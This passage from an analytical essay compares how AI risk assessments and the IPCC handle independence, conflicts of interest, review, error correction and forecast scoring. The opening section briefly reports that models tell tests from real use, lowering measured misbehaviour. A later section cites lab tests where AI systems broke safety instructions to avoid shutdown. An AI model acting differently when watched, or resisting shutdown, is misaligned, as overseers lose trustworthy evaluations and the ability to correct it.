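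Tests may make AI look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low. Researchers raise the measured rate when they design scenarios to tempt a model into misbehaving. An assessment that repeats either kind of result will pass on the error, however carefully it is worded.

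### How little ten claims can prove

Five of the ten claims were right, one was too low, one was too high and three could not be checked. With one error in each direction, the results support neither a bias towards alarm nor one towards caution. Two errors are also far too few to establish a pattern by subject, although the low one concerned a capability and the high one a harm, which would fit a theory that assessors are slow to notice progress but too ready to fear its results.

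The overall accuracy is almost as uncertain. Five of the seven checkable claims were accurate, or 71 per cent, but even if the seven were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 96 per cent. The sample wasn't random, and two of the claims aren't independent because they rest on the same series of METR tests. Whoever chose and marked the claims already knew how events had turned out, which makes it easy to favour one side without noticing.

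A proper test would need many more claims. If 70 per cent of the errors in AI reports were on the cautious side, researchers would need about 50 errors to have a good chance of distinguishing this from an even split. If one claim in five is wrong, as in the table, they would have to check about 250 claims. Ideally, people who didn't know the outcomes would choose the claims.

Finding 250 suitable claims would be difficult, because the reports contain few forecasts with both a number and a date. Of the ten, only the forecast about training computation had both. Its date is the end of this month, but outsiders still can't check it because the companies that know the answer don't disclose it.

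## Independence from governments, funders and companies

An assessment is independent to the extent that its findings do not depend on what governments want, what benefits funders and companies, or what its authors were committed to before they weighed the evidence. No report is free of all three influences, and guarding against one often exposes it to another. A panel that bars company staff loses people who know the newest models, and may need more money from governments or foundations to replace them. If governments give up the right to change the text, the authors' own convictions have more influence on it.

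According to the United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa admitted to the General Assembly in June 2026 that bringing 40 experts together does not free them from pressure by governments or by a field that depends heavily on industry money. She said of this pressure, "We felt it."

### How governments approve an IPCC summary

Governments have more say over the text of IPCC reports than over either of the big AI assessments. The procedures of the IPCC (2018) distinguish three kinds of endorsement. Governments accept the long chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without discussing each line. They adopt the longer part of the synthesis report section by section. Only the summaries for policymakers need approval line by line, which works roughly like this:

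1. The authors draft a summary from the chapters, governments send written comments, and the authors revise it.
2. Delegates and authors meet for a week or more, and the chair puts the text on a screen one sentence at a time.
3. Any delegation can object or propose other words. The authors check each proposal against the chapters and can refuse one that contradicts them.
4. If delegates get stuck, a smaller group negotiates a new version and brings it back.
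5. The sentence passes once nobody objects. If no version satisfies everyone, it usually drops out.
6. Governments then accept the chapters. Apart from minor editing, authors may change these afterwards only to make them consistent with the summary, and the IPCC (2024) lists the changes in writing.

In the last step, authors may have to change the full report to match its summary, though readers would expect the reverse. These changes should be small, because the authors have already checked the summary against the chapters.

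The sessions are slow. In February 2022, delegates spent two weeks on a 35-page summary, about two and a half pages a day. Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*, describes long disputes between rich and developing countries over the phrase "losses and damages". The 2023 session ran 49 hours over schedule. IISD, a research institute whose reporters attend the talks, noted concerns about inclusivity, since a country with one or two delegates cannot negotiate in shifts.

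IISD also found that no single delegation had dominated. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* drew on IISD's account and concluded that big emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the message. Both can be true, because when text must pass without objection, several countries can each weaken a different sentence.

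Even rare objections add up when so many governments can make them. If each of 195 governments independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a given sentence, only 14 per cent of sentences would pass without objection (0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.14). In practice, delegations act in blocs and object mainly to sentences that affect them, so a statement about who caused the emissions may take far longer to approve than one about ocean chemistry.

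### The figures that governments removed in 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary by the IPCC's Working Group III, which covers ways of limiting climate change. The authors' draft included figures that showed how emissions had changed in countries grouped by income. Emissions had grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, which include China.

The 1992 climate treaty places heavier duties on a fixed list of richer countries, and governments were due to negotiate a new agreement in Paris the following year. Some developing countries feared that others would use the income groups to argue for dividing those duties differently. Delegates could not agree, so the figures were removed. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in a public letter that governments had also cut almost three-quarters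 of the summary's text on that subject.

The volume's authors drew different lessons from Berlin. In *Science* that July, the political scientist David Victor and two colleagues argued that debating emission trends in different groups of countries could help governments bridge their differences. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. They thought facts and values were too entangled for scientists to draw the map alone, and wanted to keep governments involved.

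The figures were not neutral, because the choice of measure favours some countries in a negotiation. A chart of total emissions puts China first, while a chart of emissions per person puts the United States well ahead of China. But leaving every comparison by income out of the approved summary for policymakers also favoured some countries. The figures stayed in the chapters and the technical summary, though most officials read only the summary for policymakers.

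### What approval buys

In return, governments that approve the text find it harder to disown. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes approval as making member states active participants in the assessment. A negotiator can't easily dismiss a finding as activism when a colleague from the same ministry agreed to the wording.

A government can still reject a report's conclusions after approving its summary. In October 2018 governments approved the IPCC's summary on 1.5°C of warming after a hectic week of talks (Bose and Raman, 2018, *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*). The United States did not block the text but refused to endorse its findings. That December, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a decision to "welcome" the report. Approving the summary had made it awkward for these governments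 to attack the science but had not committed them to using it.

The trade makes most sense when governments are about to negotiate a treaty and need a set of facts that none of them disputes, and less sense when an important government doesn't want the negotiation to happen.

### The American vote

When governments negotiated the UN Panel's founding resolution, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding its administration and a bigger one in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, according to Oweke. The final text left the content of the Panel's work to its members.

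The General Assembly still had to appoint the members. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not take part.

The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) also quotes her as saying that AI governance is "not a matter for the UN to dictate".

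The complaint fits the Global Dialogue better than the Panel, which summarises research, though neither body can make rules. The American position was also broader than this one vote. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the White House prefers American technological dominance to global standards that Russia and China could shape. Better methods or a more careful summary would probably not have won White House support.

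The United States also declined to back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. American officials had commented on earlier versions but did not sign the final one. The 2025 edition had listed the US Department of Commerce among its supporters. It is unclear whether the officials objected to the content. The month before the 2026 report came out, the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

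Neither refusal changed the text of the reports. If governments had to approve the text line by line, the one that voted against the UN panel's membership could have blocked any sentence in the panel's summary, including the one on America's share of the world's AI computing power. This is a strong argument for leaving the text of AI assessments to their authors, though it also means that no government has to defend what they write.

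The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed a compromise in which a council of governments would review the annual report and could record objections in footnotes without deleting the findings.

Governments also influence the assessments without editing them. They set the UN panel's deadline and excluded military AI from its scope. Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, holds its copyright and supplies nine of the 14 people in its secretariat. According to Oweke, member states wanted several UN agencies to support the panel, rather than putting the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge. Yet the head of that office, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the panel's secretariat. The United Nations says the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, but its staff organise meetings, handle publicity and raise money.

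### Who pays

The founding resolution asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources". Governments declined to provide new money, which left the Panel to depend on donors. When a reporter pointed out to Secretary-General António Guterres that the UN itself expected to run out of money in July, he said he had no doubt that funding would turn up for a purpose of global interest, according to the UN transcript.

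The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks four of its funders in its preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Spain also helped lead the negotiations that created the Panel and hosted its first in-person meeting. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings.

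Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source. This protects against a donor asking for a sentence to be changed, but does little to stop a panel from going easy on a donor without being asked.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the Panel names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions. Amounts matter because a panel can offend a donor who pays 5 per cent of its budget with little risk, but not one who pays 60 per cent. Tucker and colleagues say that the missing details are not evidence of capture. They also disclose that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, adds that it has received money from Omidyar, one of the Panel's donors, though this didn't prevent it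 from publishing this criticism.

On 25 September, four days after the Panel announced its brief on the breach by OpenAI's agents, the British newspaper Byline Times made a more serious charge. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but that word doesn't establish whether the conflicts were new to the UN, or whether members had already declared them and officials had dealt with them.

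Such ties can be indirect. LawZero, the non-profit research organisation Bengio founded, started in 2025 with money from several donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also funded Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which each employ one of the writers of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Such donors may want a company they backed to succeed, or may fund safety research because they fear what that company is building, so it is hard to predict whether their money would push a report towards reassurance or alarm. It could more easily influence which questions researchers study.

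British public money connects some of the same people. In April 2025 the government announced that it would award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded. One practical reason, according to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), was that Mila could hire the research and writing staff who would work under Bengio on the international report. Officials assessed possible conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but have not published the assessment.

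The UK AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board and leads one of the 60 projects it supports. His organisation, LawZero, has a grant of up to £697,756 for that project, about 2.6 per cent of the fund. So companies that Bengio's reports assess contribute to a fund that pays for some of LawZero's research.

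There are reasons to worry less about this connection. The AI Security Institute used expert reviewers to choose the projects from more than 800 applications. A minister told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no part in choosing grants, and the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. But the published answer did not address a question about which interests the board's members had declared and whether any had stepped aside. Kahl treats these gaps as questions for the institutions, not as allegations against Bengio.

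### Company staff and declarations of interest

By Oweke's count, four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Oweke doubts that governments can shield the experts from the industry, because some of the companies face accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

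The count leaves out companies elsewhere. Ukraine abstained from the February vote because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate cited a potential conflict of interest, saying the expert had a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov has been a managing director at Sber, Russia's largest bank.

Both employers' products appear in the Panel's preliminary report. It gives an accuracy figure for an unnamed medical assistant, taken from an article about a product of Sber's health business, and its executive summary praises DeepMind's AlphaFold. Nothing suggests that Neznamov or Barral wrote those passages, and AlphaFold would belong in almost any report on AI in science. But the Panel did not publish its members' declarations with the report, so readers can't check whether anyone recused themselves.

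Company staff have a smaller role in the *International AI Safety Report*, because they only comment on a draft by Bengio and colleagues. A company can correct a mistake about its own model or argue for a more favourable description of it. The writers can reject such a request, but they may have no independent way to check a claim about an unreleased model. The report therefore still depends on company evidence, even though company staff don't write it.

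Tucker and colleagues compare how scientific bodies handle members' interests. The table adds the UN Panel.

| Body | How it handles members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's declaration in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Keeps individual declarations confidential; a standing committee reviews them |
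| UN AI Panel | Requires disclosure; published no individual declarations with its first report |

According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including having candidates step aside from some of the work. This is closer to the IPCC's approach than Tucker and colleagues' criticism might suggest. But when declarations are confidential, outsiders have to trust whoever reads them.

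The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for having none. The policy covers professional, financial and other interests that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. It classes a strongly held opinion as a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and organisers should manage bias by choosing authors with a range of views. An oil company employee and an environmental campaigner can therefore both write for the IPCC.

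This leaves much to the organisers, as a case from the same year shows. In May 2011 the IPCC announced that renewables could supply close to 80 per cent of the world's energy by mid-century. The figure came from the most optimistic of the four scenarios, out of more than 160, that the authors had examined closely. One of the people behind that scenario worked for Greenpeace and was also a lead author of the IPCC report. The report covered the whole range of scenarios, so the balance among its authors had partly worked, but most journalists first saw the press release, which gave the 80 per cent figure.

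### One scientist at the head of two assessments

Bengio has chaired both editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN Panel and campaigns publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. Kahl notes that Bengio's last documented term at the international report ended on 31 March 2026, four weeks after the UN Panel elected him, and reports finding no record of a renewal. Bengio also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute.

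A Chair who believes that AI could escape human control may honestly think that a study of that danger deserves a page and a study of biased hiring software only a sentence. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They object that the Panel never explained how it ranked its topics, though they don't question anyone's integrity.

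The preliminary report only partly supports their criticism. The Panel's chapter on human rights, information and democracy is about as long as its chapter on security, systems and the environment, and the executive summary lists abuse images and harm to mental health before catastrophic outcomes. The criticism fits the September brief better, because the Panel chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief.

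Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a safer alternative to autonomous agents. The UN Panel's finding that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking therefore strengthens the case for funding LawZero. The finding may be entirely correct, and Bengio doesn't stand to get rich from it, but readers should know about the connection.

People who have spent decades on a subject usually have convictions about it, so a panel that admitted only people without a view would consist mostly of people who hadn't studied the question. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the methods behind today's AI. By his own account, he began to take the danger of losing control of AI seriously only in 2023, after seeing what ChatGPT could do. If so, his alarm comes partly from his expertise, and excluding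 him for it would mean excluding an expert for reaching a conclusion. Researchers who consider such fears overblown have convictions too.

This is a convincing reason to have Bengio on both teams, alongside people who disagree with him. It is a weaker reason to have him lead both, because a Chair can settle disputes as well as contribute expertise. Suppose the Chair puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30 per cent and the other 39 authors put it at 10 per cent on average. If everyone has equal weight, the group's figure is 10.5 per cent. If settling disputes in effect gives the Chair a third of the weight, the figure is about 17 per cent.

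The UN Panel divides authority more equally than the *International AI Safety Report* does. Bengio shares the chair with Ressa, a journalist. Members chose which of seven working groups to join and could attend the others' meetings, and an editorial group with volunteers from each working group made the urgent decisions. The Chair of the *International AI Safety Report* had authority over its scope and over the choice of writers and senior advisers, and those choices can affect the result before anyone makes an estimate.

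Nobody planned for one person to hold both posts. Britain appointed Bengio to the first, and the Panel's members elected him to the second. Kahl suggests that one such honour may lead to another, noting that Britain cited Bengio's seat on a UN advisory board as a credential when it appointed him. Each institution can make a defensible choice without considering the combined effect of the appointments. Both had enough other qualified people to choose from. A government that found the same warning in both reports would have more reason to believe it if a different person had led each one.

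## Review, correction and other safeguards

Independent authors still misread studies and copy dates incorrectly, and funding rules can't prevent these mistakes. Assessment bodies have developed several ways to catch them before publication or correct them afterwards. The main obstacle for AI assessors is time, because they have months to produce a report, while the IPCC has years. But some safeguards delay a report far more than others, and a few don't delay it at all.

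### Open review

IPCC authors send out two full drafts. Experts comment on the first, experts and governments comment on the second, and the authors answer in writing. At least two review editors for each chapter check that the authors have dealt properly with the objections, though the authors have the final say. The IPCC later publishes the comments and answers.

Reviewers sent about 90,000 comments on the drafts of the 2007 assessment, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010). The volume on climate impacts alone drew 37,078. Experts made 22,205 of these on the first draft and 10,826 on the second, and governments made the other 4,047.

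Even so, that volume contained the false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University noticed that the glaciers couldn't both disappear and shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The authors' note on his comment reads "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted the claim for the western Himalaya, where some glaciers were growing, and named papers to consult. The authors replied that they couldn't get hold of the papers. The Indian government objected to the conclusion in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "very drastic" and asking for a reference or a deletion, and the claim did not appear in the final summary.

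So reviewers did find the problem, and the process failed because the authors didn't act on the comments. A review editor who insisted on an answer would have helped more than additional comments. The InterAcademy Council found that authors on a tight schedule don't always revise their text adequately, and that review editors don't always demand an explanation when authors reject a comment. It suggested that the editors list the most important objections so that authors could concentrate on those. It also pointed out that the scientists who lead a working group choose its review editors, so the check is not fully independent.

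Publishing the comments also lets outsiders trace errors. They could reconstruct how the glacier error happened only because the IPCC had kept a record of every comment and answer. Readers of the *International AI Safety Report* can't see what its outside reviewers objected to or how the writers replied, and the UN Panel describes no outside review.

Open review can lead journalists to publish draft conclusions that later change, and campaigners could swamp the authors with comments. Some of the people the InterAcademy Council consulted wanted reviewers to support their objections with evidence, which would make it harder for campaigners to do this.

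Answering review comments would be manageable for a short report. The impacts volume received about 37 comments per page. At that rate, the roughly 40 pages of text in the UN Panel's report would have received about 1,500. If each took 15 minutes to answer, the total would be 375 hours, or a little over nine hours for each of the 40 members. The schedule is the bigger difficulty, because reviewers need two or three weeks to read and authors need time to revise. A single round would have added about a month to a three-month schedule. Because the July deadline was fixed, the Panel could have made room for that round only by covering fewer subjects.

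### What the IPCC changed after 2010

The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures at the request of the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair. It did not reassess the climate science. A 12-member committee under the economist Harold Shapiro took evidence from more than 400 people and sent its draft to 12 outside reviewers. The committee finished in about five months, under a $950,000 contract.

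The IPCC acted quickly on much of the advice. By November 2010 its chair could report progress on transparency, its use of sources that had not been peer reviewed, how it described uncertainty, and public communications, according to the InterAcademy Council's *2010 Annual Report of the IAC Executive Director*. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors.

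The IPCC was more resistant to other advice. The committee wanted a small executive to make decisions between the IPCC's annual meetings, with three independent members, including people from outside climate science. The IPCC created the executive but filled it with its own office-holders.

It is hard to tell how much the reforms improved the reports. No later mistake has caused a scandal like the one over the glaciers, but that may be partly luck. IPCC authors were still using the uncertainty terms inconsistently eight years after the new guidance, so written guidance can change practice less than its drafters hope.

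### An audit of 32 statements

The Dutch parliament asked for a different kind of check in January 2010, after news of the glacier error and of a wrong figure about the Netherlands. For the resulting report, *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency traced each of the 32 statements about regional impacts in the IPCC's most condensed summary back through the longer summaries and the chapters, in many cases as far as the cited studies.

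None of the 32 contained a significant error. One gave a slightly wrong range. It said that climate change would expose 75 to 250 million Africans to increased water stress by 2020, but the auditors thought the range should have been 90 to 220 million. Seven contained information that the auditors could not trace well enough to the chapters or the references.

They found a worse mistake in the chapter on Africa. A study had projected that extreme winds and turbulence over fishing grounds off the west coast would become 50 to 60 per cent less frequent. The IPCC authors had misreported this as a 50 to 60 per cent fall in the fisheries' productivity.

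The audit also showed that a summary can influence readers one way even when it contains no errors. For Africa, the IPCC listed crops whose yields would probably fall but not those whose yields would probably rise. Martin Parry, who had co-chaired the working group, replied that most impacts were harmful, and that people could often benefit from the good ones without help from policy. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency accepted that highlighting dangers was useful, but thought the IPCC should have told readers it was doing so.

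Audits also need outside checks. The agency had supplied the wrong Dutch figure, that 55 per cent of the country lies below sea level. The true share is 26 per cent, and another 29 per cent is at risk of flooding from rivers. The agency's staff had also contributed to IPCC reports. The Dutch academy of sciences supervised the audit to guard against bias, and IPCC authors commented on a draft. They accepted that 12 of the 35 errors and other criticisms needed correction, according to BBC News' *Dutch review backs UN climate panel report*.

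This kind of audit can find a claim that its source doesn't support, but not a study the authors overlooked. It also takes fairly little work. Two people who hadn't written the UN Panel's three-page summary could probably trace every claim in it to its source in a week or two. For the full report, they could check a random sample of the 386 references. If a tenth of those references failed to support the text, a sample of 40 would have at least a 98 per cent chance of including one of them.

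Section numbers in the summary, like the IPCC's, make it much easier to audit. The IPCC's "traceable accounts" should help too, but the Dutch auditors had the impression that authors had never fully provided them, although the request dated back to the previous assessment. Authors are more likely to keep providing section numbers, because anyone can see when one is missing.

### Correcting errors after publication

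Anyone can report a suspected mistake in an IPCC report by emailing the address on the IPCC's *Errata* page with the chapter, page and line. Under the protocol adopted by the IPCC (2011), the current leaders of the working group first decide whether the complaint deserves attention. If the chapter's authors agree that they made a mistake, they write a correction.

If they disagree, the case goes to a small review group. If the dispute continues, it goes to at least three experts who did not help lead or write either the old assessment or the current one. If that also fails, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", in which it tells readers about the claimed error and leaves the question to a later assessment. The deadlines for a case disputed at every stage add up to eight months, not counting the time spent seeking agreement.

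The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody can use it to add later research, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). That makes sense for a body that publishes a new assessment every few years. In AI, a correct statement can be badly out of date within eight months, so assessors need one list for mistakes and another for new evidence. Readers need to know why a number changed, because a mistake, unlike new evidence, is a reason to trust the authors less.

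The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises to update its report throughout the year, but neither its account of how it worked nor its list of next steps mentions a way to report errors. Such a process would help with mistakes like the wrong start year given for the report's figure on new jobs, which a one-line correction would fix.

The Dutch auditors opened a public website for a month to test whether critics would overwhelm a panel with complaints, as a panel might fear. They received 40 submissions, which one member of staff could handle. Five concerned the chapters they were auditing, and they used two.

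### Grading the evidence

Bommasani points to medicine as a field with a more mature way of deciding which evidence is good enough for policy. Its best-known system is GRADE, which health organisations around the world use when they write guidelines. Raters judge all the evidence on one outcome together and call it high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Raters then lower the grade for any of five reasons:

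- the studies have flaws in their design or conduct;
- their results disagree;
- they tested different people or conditions from the ones that matter;
- they contain too little data for a precise answer;
- researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished.

Raters can also raise the grade of observational evidence, for instance if the effect is very large.

GRADE would give different grades to claims that now look alike in the UN Panel's report. The Panel cites a randomised trial for its claim about AI in breast screening, so that evidence would start with a high grade. Its claim that AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown comes from laboratory tests, so raters would mark that evidence down as a guide to ordinary use, and a minister could see both the low grade and the reason for it.

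In 2016 Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues found that GRADE ratings poorly predicted which medical findings would hold up as new studies arrived. GRADE is also better suited to questions about the effect of a treatment or tool than to forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Raters have to discuss each outcome at length, so a panel short of time could grade only its 20 or so most important findings.

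Neither AI assessment uses GRADE. Bengio and colleagues come closest by marking industry ties with asterisks, but the asterisks don't show how strong the evidence is.

### Signed minority statements

A panel member who disagrees with a finding can write a short, signed dissent and have the panel print it with the report. Readers then know which finding is in dispute and why. The other authors also have a reason to fix weak passages before someone criticises them in public.

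The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster, wrote a personal appendix on the space shuttle's reliability and threatened to take his name off the report if the commission left it out. The appendix showed that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 110 more missions after Challenger and lost one more shuttle, Columbia. The engineers' figure implies about one loss in that many flights, and the managers' figure implies about 0.001.

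Some panel members will use dissents to repeat their government's position or to get attention, and lobbyists can quote a single dissent as though half the panel agreed with it. It helps to limit the length of each dissent and print the number of members who support it.

Ciarán Seoighe's notes in the 2024 interim report show that an AI assessment can print dissent without losing its authority. The UN Panel says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements, but it printed no dissents by its own members. A 200-word dissent would have taken each member no more than an afternoon to write.

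### A second team

A second team can answer the same questions from the same evidence without seeing the first team's draft. Any difference between the answers shows how much they depend on the authors' choices.

Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same data on football and asked whether referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. In results published in 2018, 20 teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The disagreement came from the teams' decisions about how to analyse the data. An assessment panel makes such decisions too, and also chooses which studies to read.

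Systematic reviewers already use a small version of this safeguard, in which two people screen each study separately and compare their decisions. A full second panel would double the cost, but the organizers of an AI risk assessment could ask five outsiders to answer the ten most important questions. The outsiders could work while the main panel was writing, so they would raise the cost but add little delay.

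Neither AI assessment describes a second team, and the two overlap too much to do the job for each other.

### Forecasts that somebody can score

Scoring gives authors a reason not to exaggerate a danger or play it down. The usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − outcome)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

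| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 without knowing anything, so a useful forecaster has to do better than that.

The formula rewards honesty. If the forecaster believes that the true chance is *q* but announces *p*, the score to expect is

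(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is a penalty that disappears when forecasters state their real belief. The second part depends only on how uncertain the event is. Suppose an expert thinks a serious AI incident has a 10 per cent chance of happening this year but says 30 per cent to get ministers' attention. The expert's expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. An expert who says 2 per cent to avoid looking alarmist is also penalised, but less.

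Overconfidence also worsens a panel's Brier score, where lower is better. If events happen 70 per cent of the time and a panel gives them a 70 per cent probability, it will score 0.21 on average. If it gives them 90 per cent, it will score 0.25, the same as a panel that always says 50 per cent.

In forecasting tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that less than an hour of training in probability improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent. The questions were about world politics and mostly resolved within a year, so training may help less with questions about AI ten years from now.

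To let others score it, an assessment would have to publish:

- an event that two strangers would agree had or hadn't happened;
- a date;
- a probability, with the spread of the members' own estimates;
- the source that will settle the question;
- afterwards, the result of every forecast, including the embarrassing ones.

An invented example is "There is a 70 per cent chance that, by the end of 2027, METR will have reported an AI system that succeeds at least half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours."

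A single forecast is almost no evidence of a panel's accuracy. If a panel made every forecast with 70 per cent confidence and was right 70 per cent of the time, it would need about 85 unrelated forecasts to show convincingly that it was better than a coin toss. At 30 a year, the UN Panel could reach that number within its members' three-year term. Somebody else should choose at least some of the questions, because a panel could otherwise get an excellent score by choosing easy ones, such as whether the next AI summit will end with a declaration.

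Scoring forecasts can't show whether the most important warnings were accurate. If no catastrophe happens, an expert who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 0.0001 and one who said 10 per cent scores 0.01 (lower is better), but a single case can't show whose estimate was closer to the truth. A panel can instead be scored on forecasts of earlier developments, such as the next level of capability or the number of reported break-ins by AI agents. If its members forecast these well, that is some reason to listen to them about catastrophes, though the skills may not carry over.

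The *International AI Safety Report* draws on outside forecasts, which is a start, but neither assessment has published scores for its forecasts. A panel would need a few days to write 30 forecasts, and all the scoring would come after publication.

### Frequent updates

If a report won't stay current for six years, assessors can revise it more often. Medical researchers do this with "living" systematic reviews, which they update as new studies appear. In *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact*, de Rijke, van den Hurk and colleagues (2025) ask what a living version of an IPCC report would look like and how it should preserve earlier versions.

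A change log is the simplest way to show readers what has changed. It gives the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason for each change. For example, an entry might record that the UN Panel changed "the speed of materials discovery" to "the speed of data collection" because the first wording was wrong. Another might record that the Panel revised a statement about AI agents because of an incident in July. An official who had quoted the old text could then quickly check whether it still held.

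Bengio's two key updates and the UN Panel's thematic briefs add new material, but readers have to work out which sentences in the main report they replace. Frequent updates also create more texts to review, so each one should be short.

### AI tools for finding and checking sources

The IPCC's 2022 volume on impacts had 270 authors and drew on more than 34,000 papers and reports, about 126 per author. The UN Panel cited 386 references, fewer than ten per member. Its members could easily have read that many, but they may have had too little time to look for work they had missed.

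AI can now do much of this searching. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues tested a system built on language models that screens studies for medical reviews. It found about 97 per cent of the relevant studies, compared with about 82 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. It also reproduced and updated 12 published reviews in two days. But the developers were testing their own system, and medical studies follow standard formats, which makes them easier to screen than the company reports and blog posts used in assessments of AI risk.

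de Rijke and colleagues warn that researchers know very little about how well such tools work on climate impacts, and that most of what they do know comes from English-language papers. Because the tools work best where there is plenty of data, they could make neglected regions even less visible. The researchers also want "zero tolerance for black boxes", meaning that authors must be able to explain how a tool selected the evidence.

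Panels that assess AI have an extra problem, because the companies they assess make the best tools for selecting studies. A panel that used one company's model to select studies about that company would need to check the result with another company's model. If both big AI assessments used the same model, they could overlook the same studies.

It is safer to start by checking citations. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had checked the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference and found about 100 invented references, in some 50 papers, that peer reviewers had missed.

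Much of this checking doesn't require AI. References 130 and 131 in the UN Panel's report are the same article on flattering chatbots, and two papers are listed with the same web address. A program that compares titles and web addresses would have caught both errors. The Panel also cites a study of ordinary laptops as evidence about AI tools. That mismatch is harder to catch because it requires reading the study. A language model could flag it in seconds, but a person should still decide whether the citation is wrong.

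### What fits into three months

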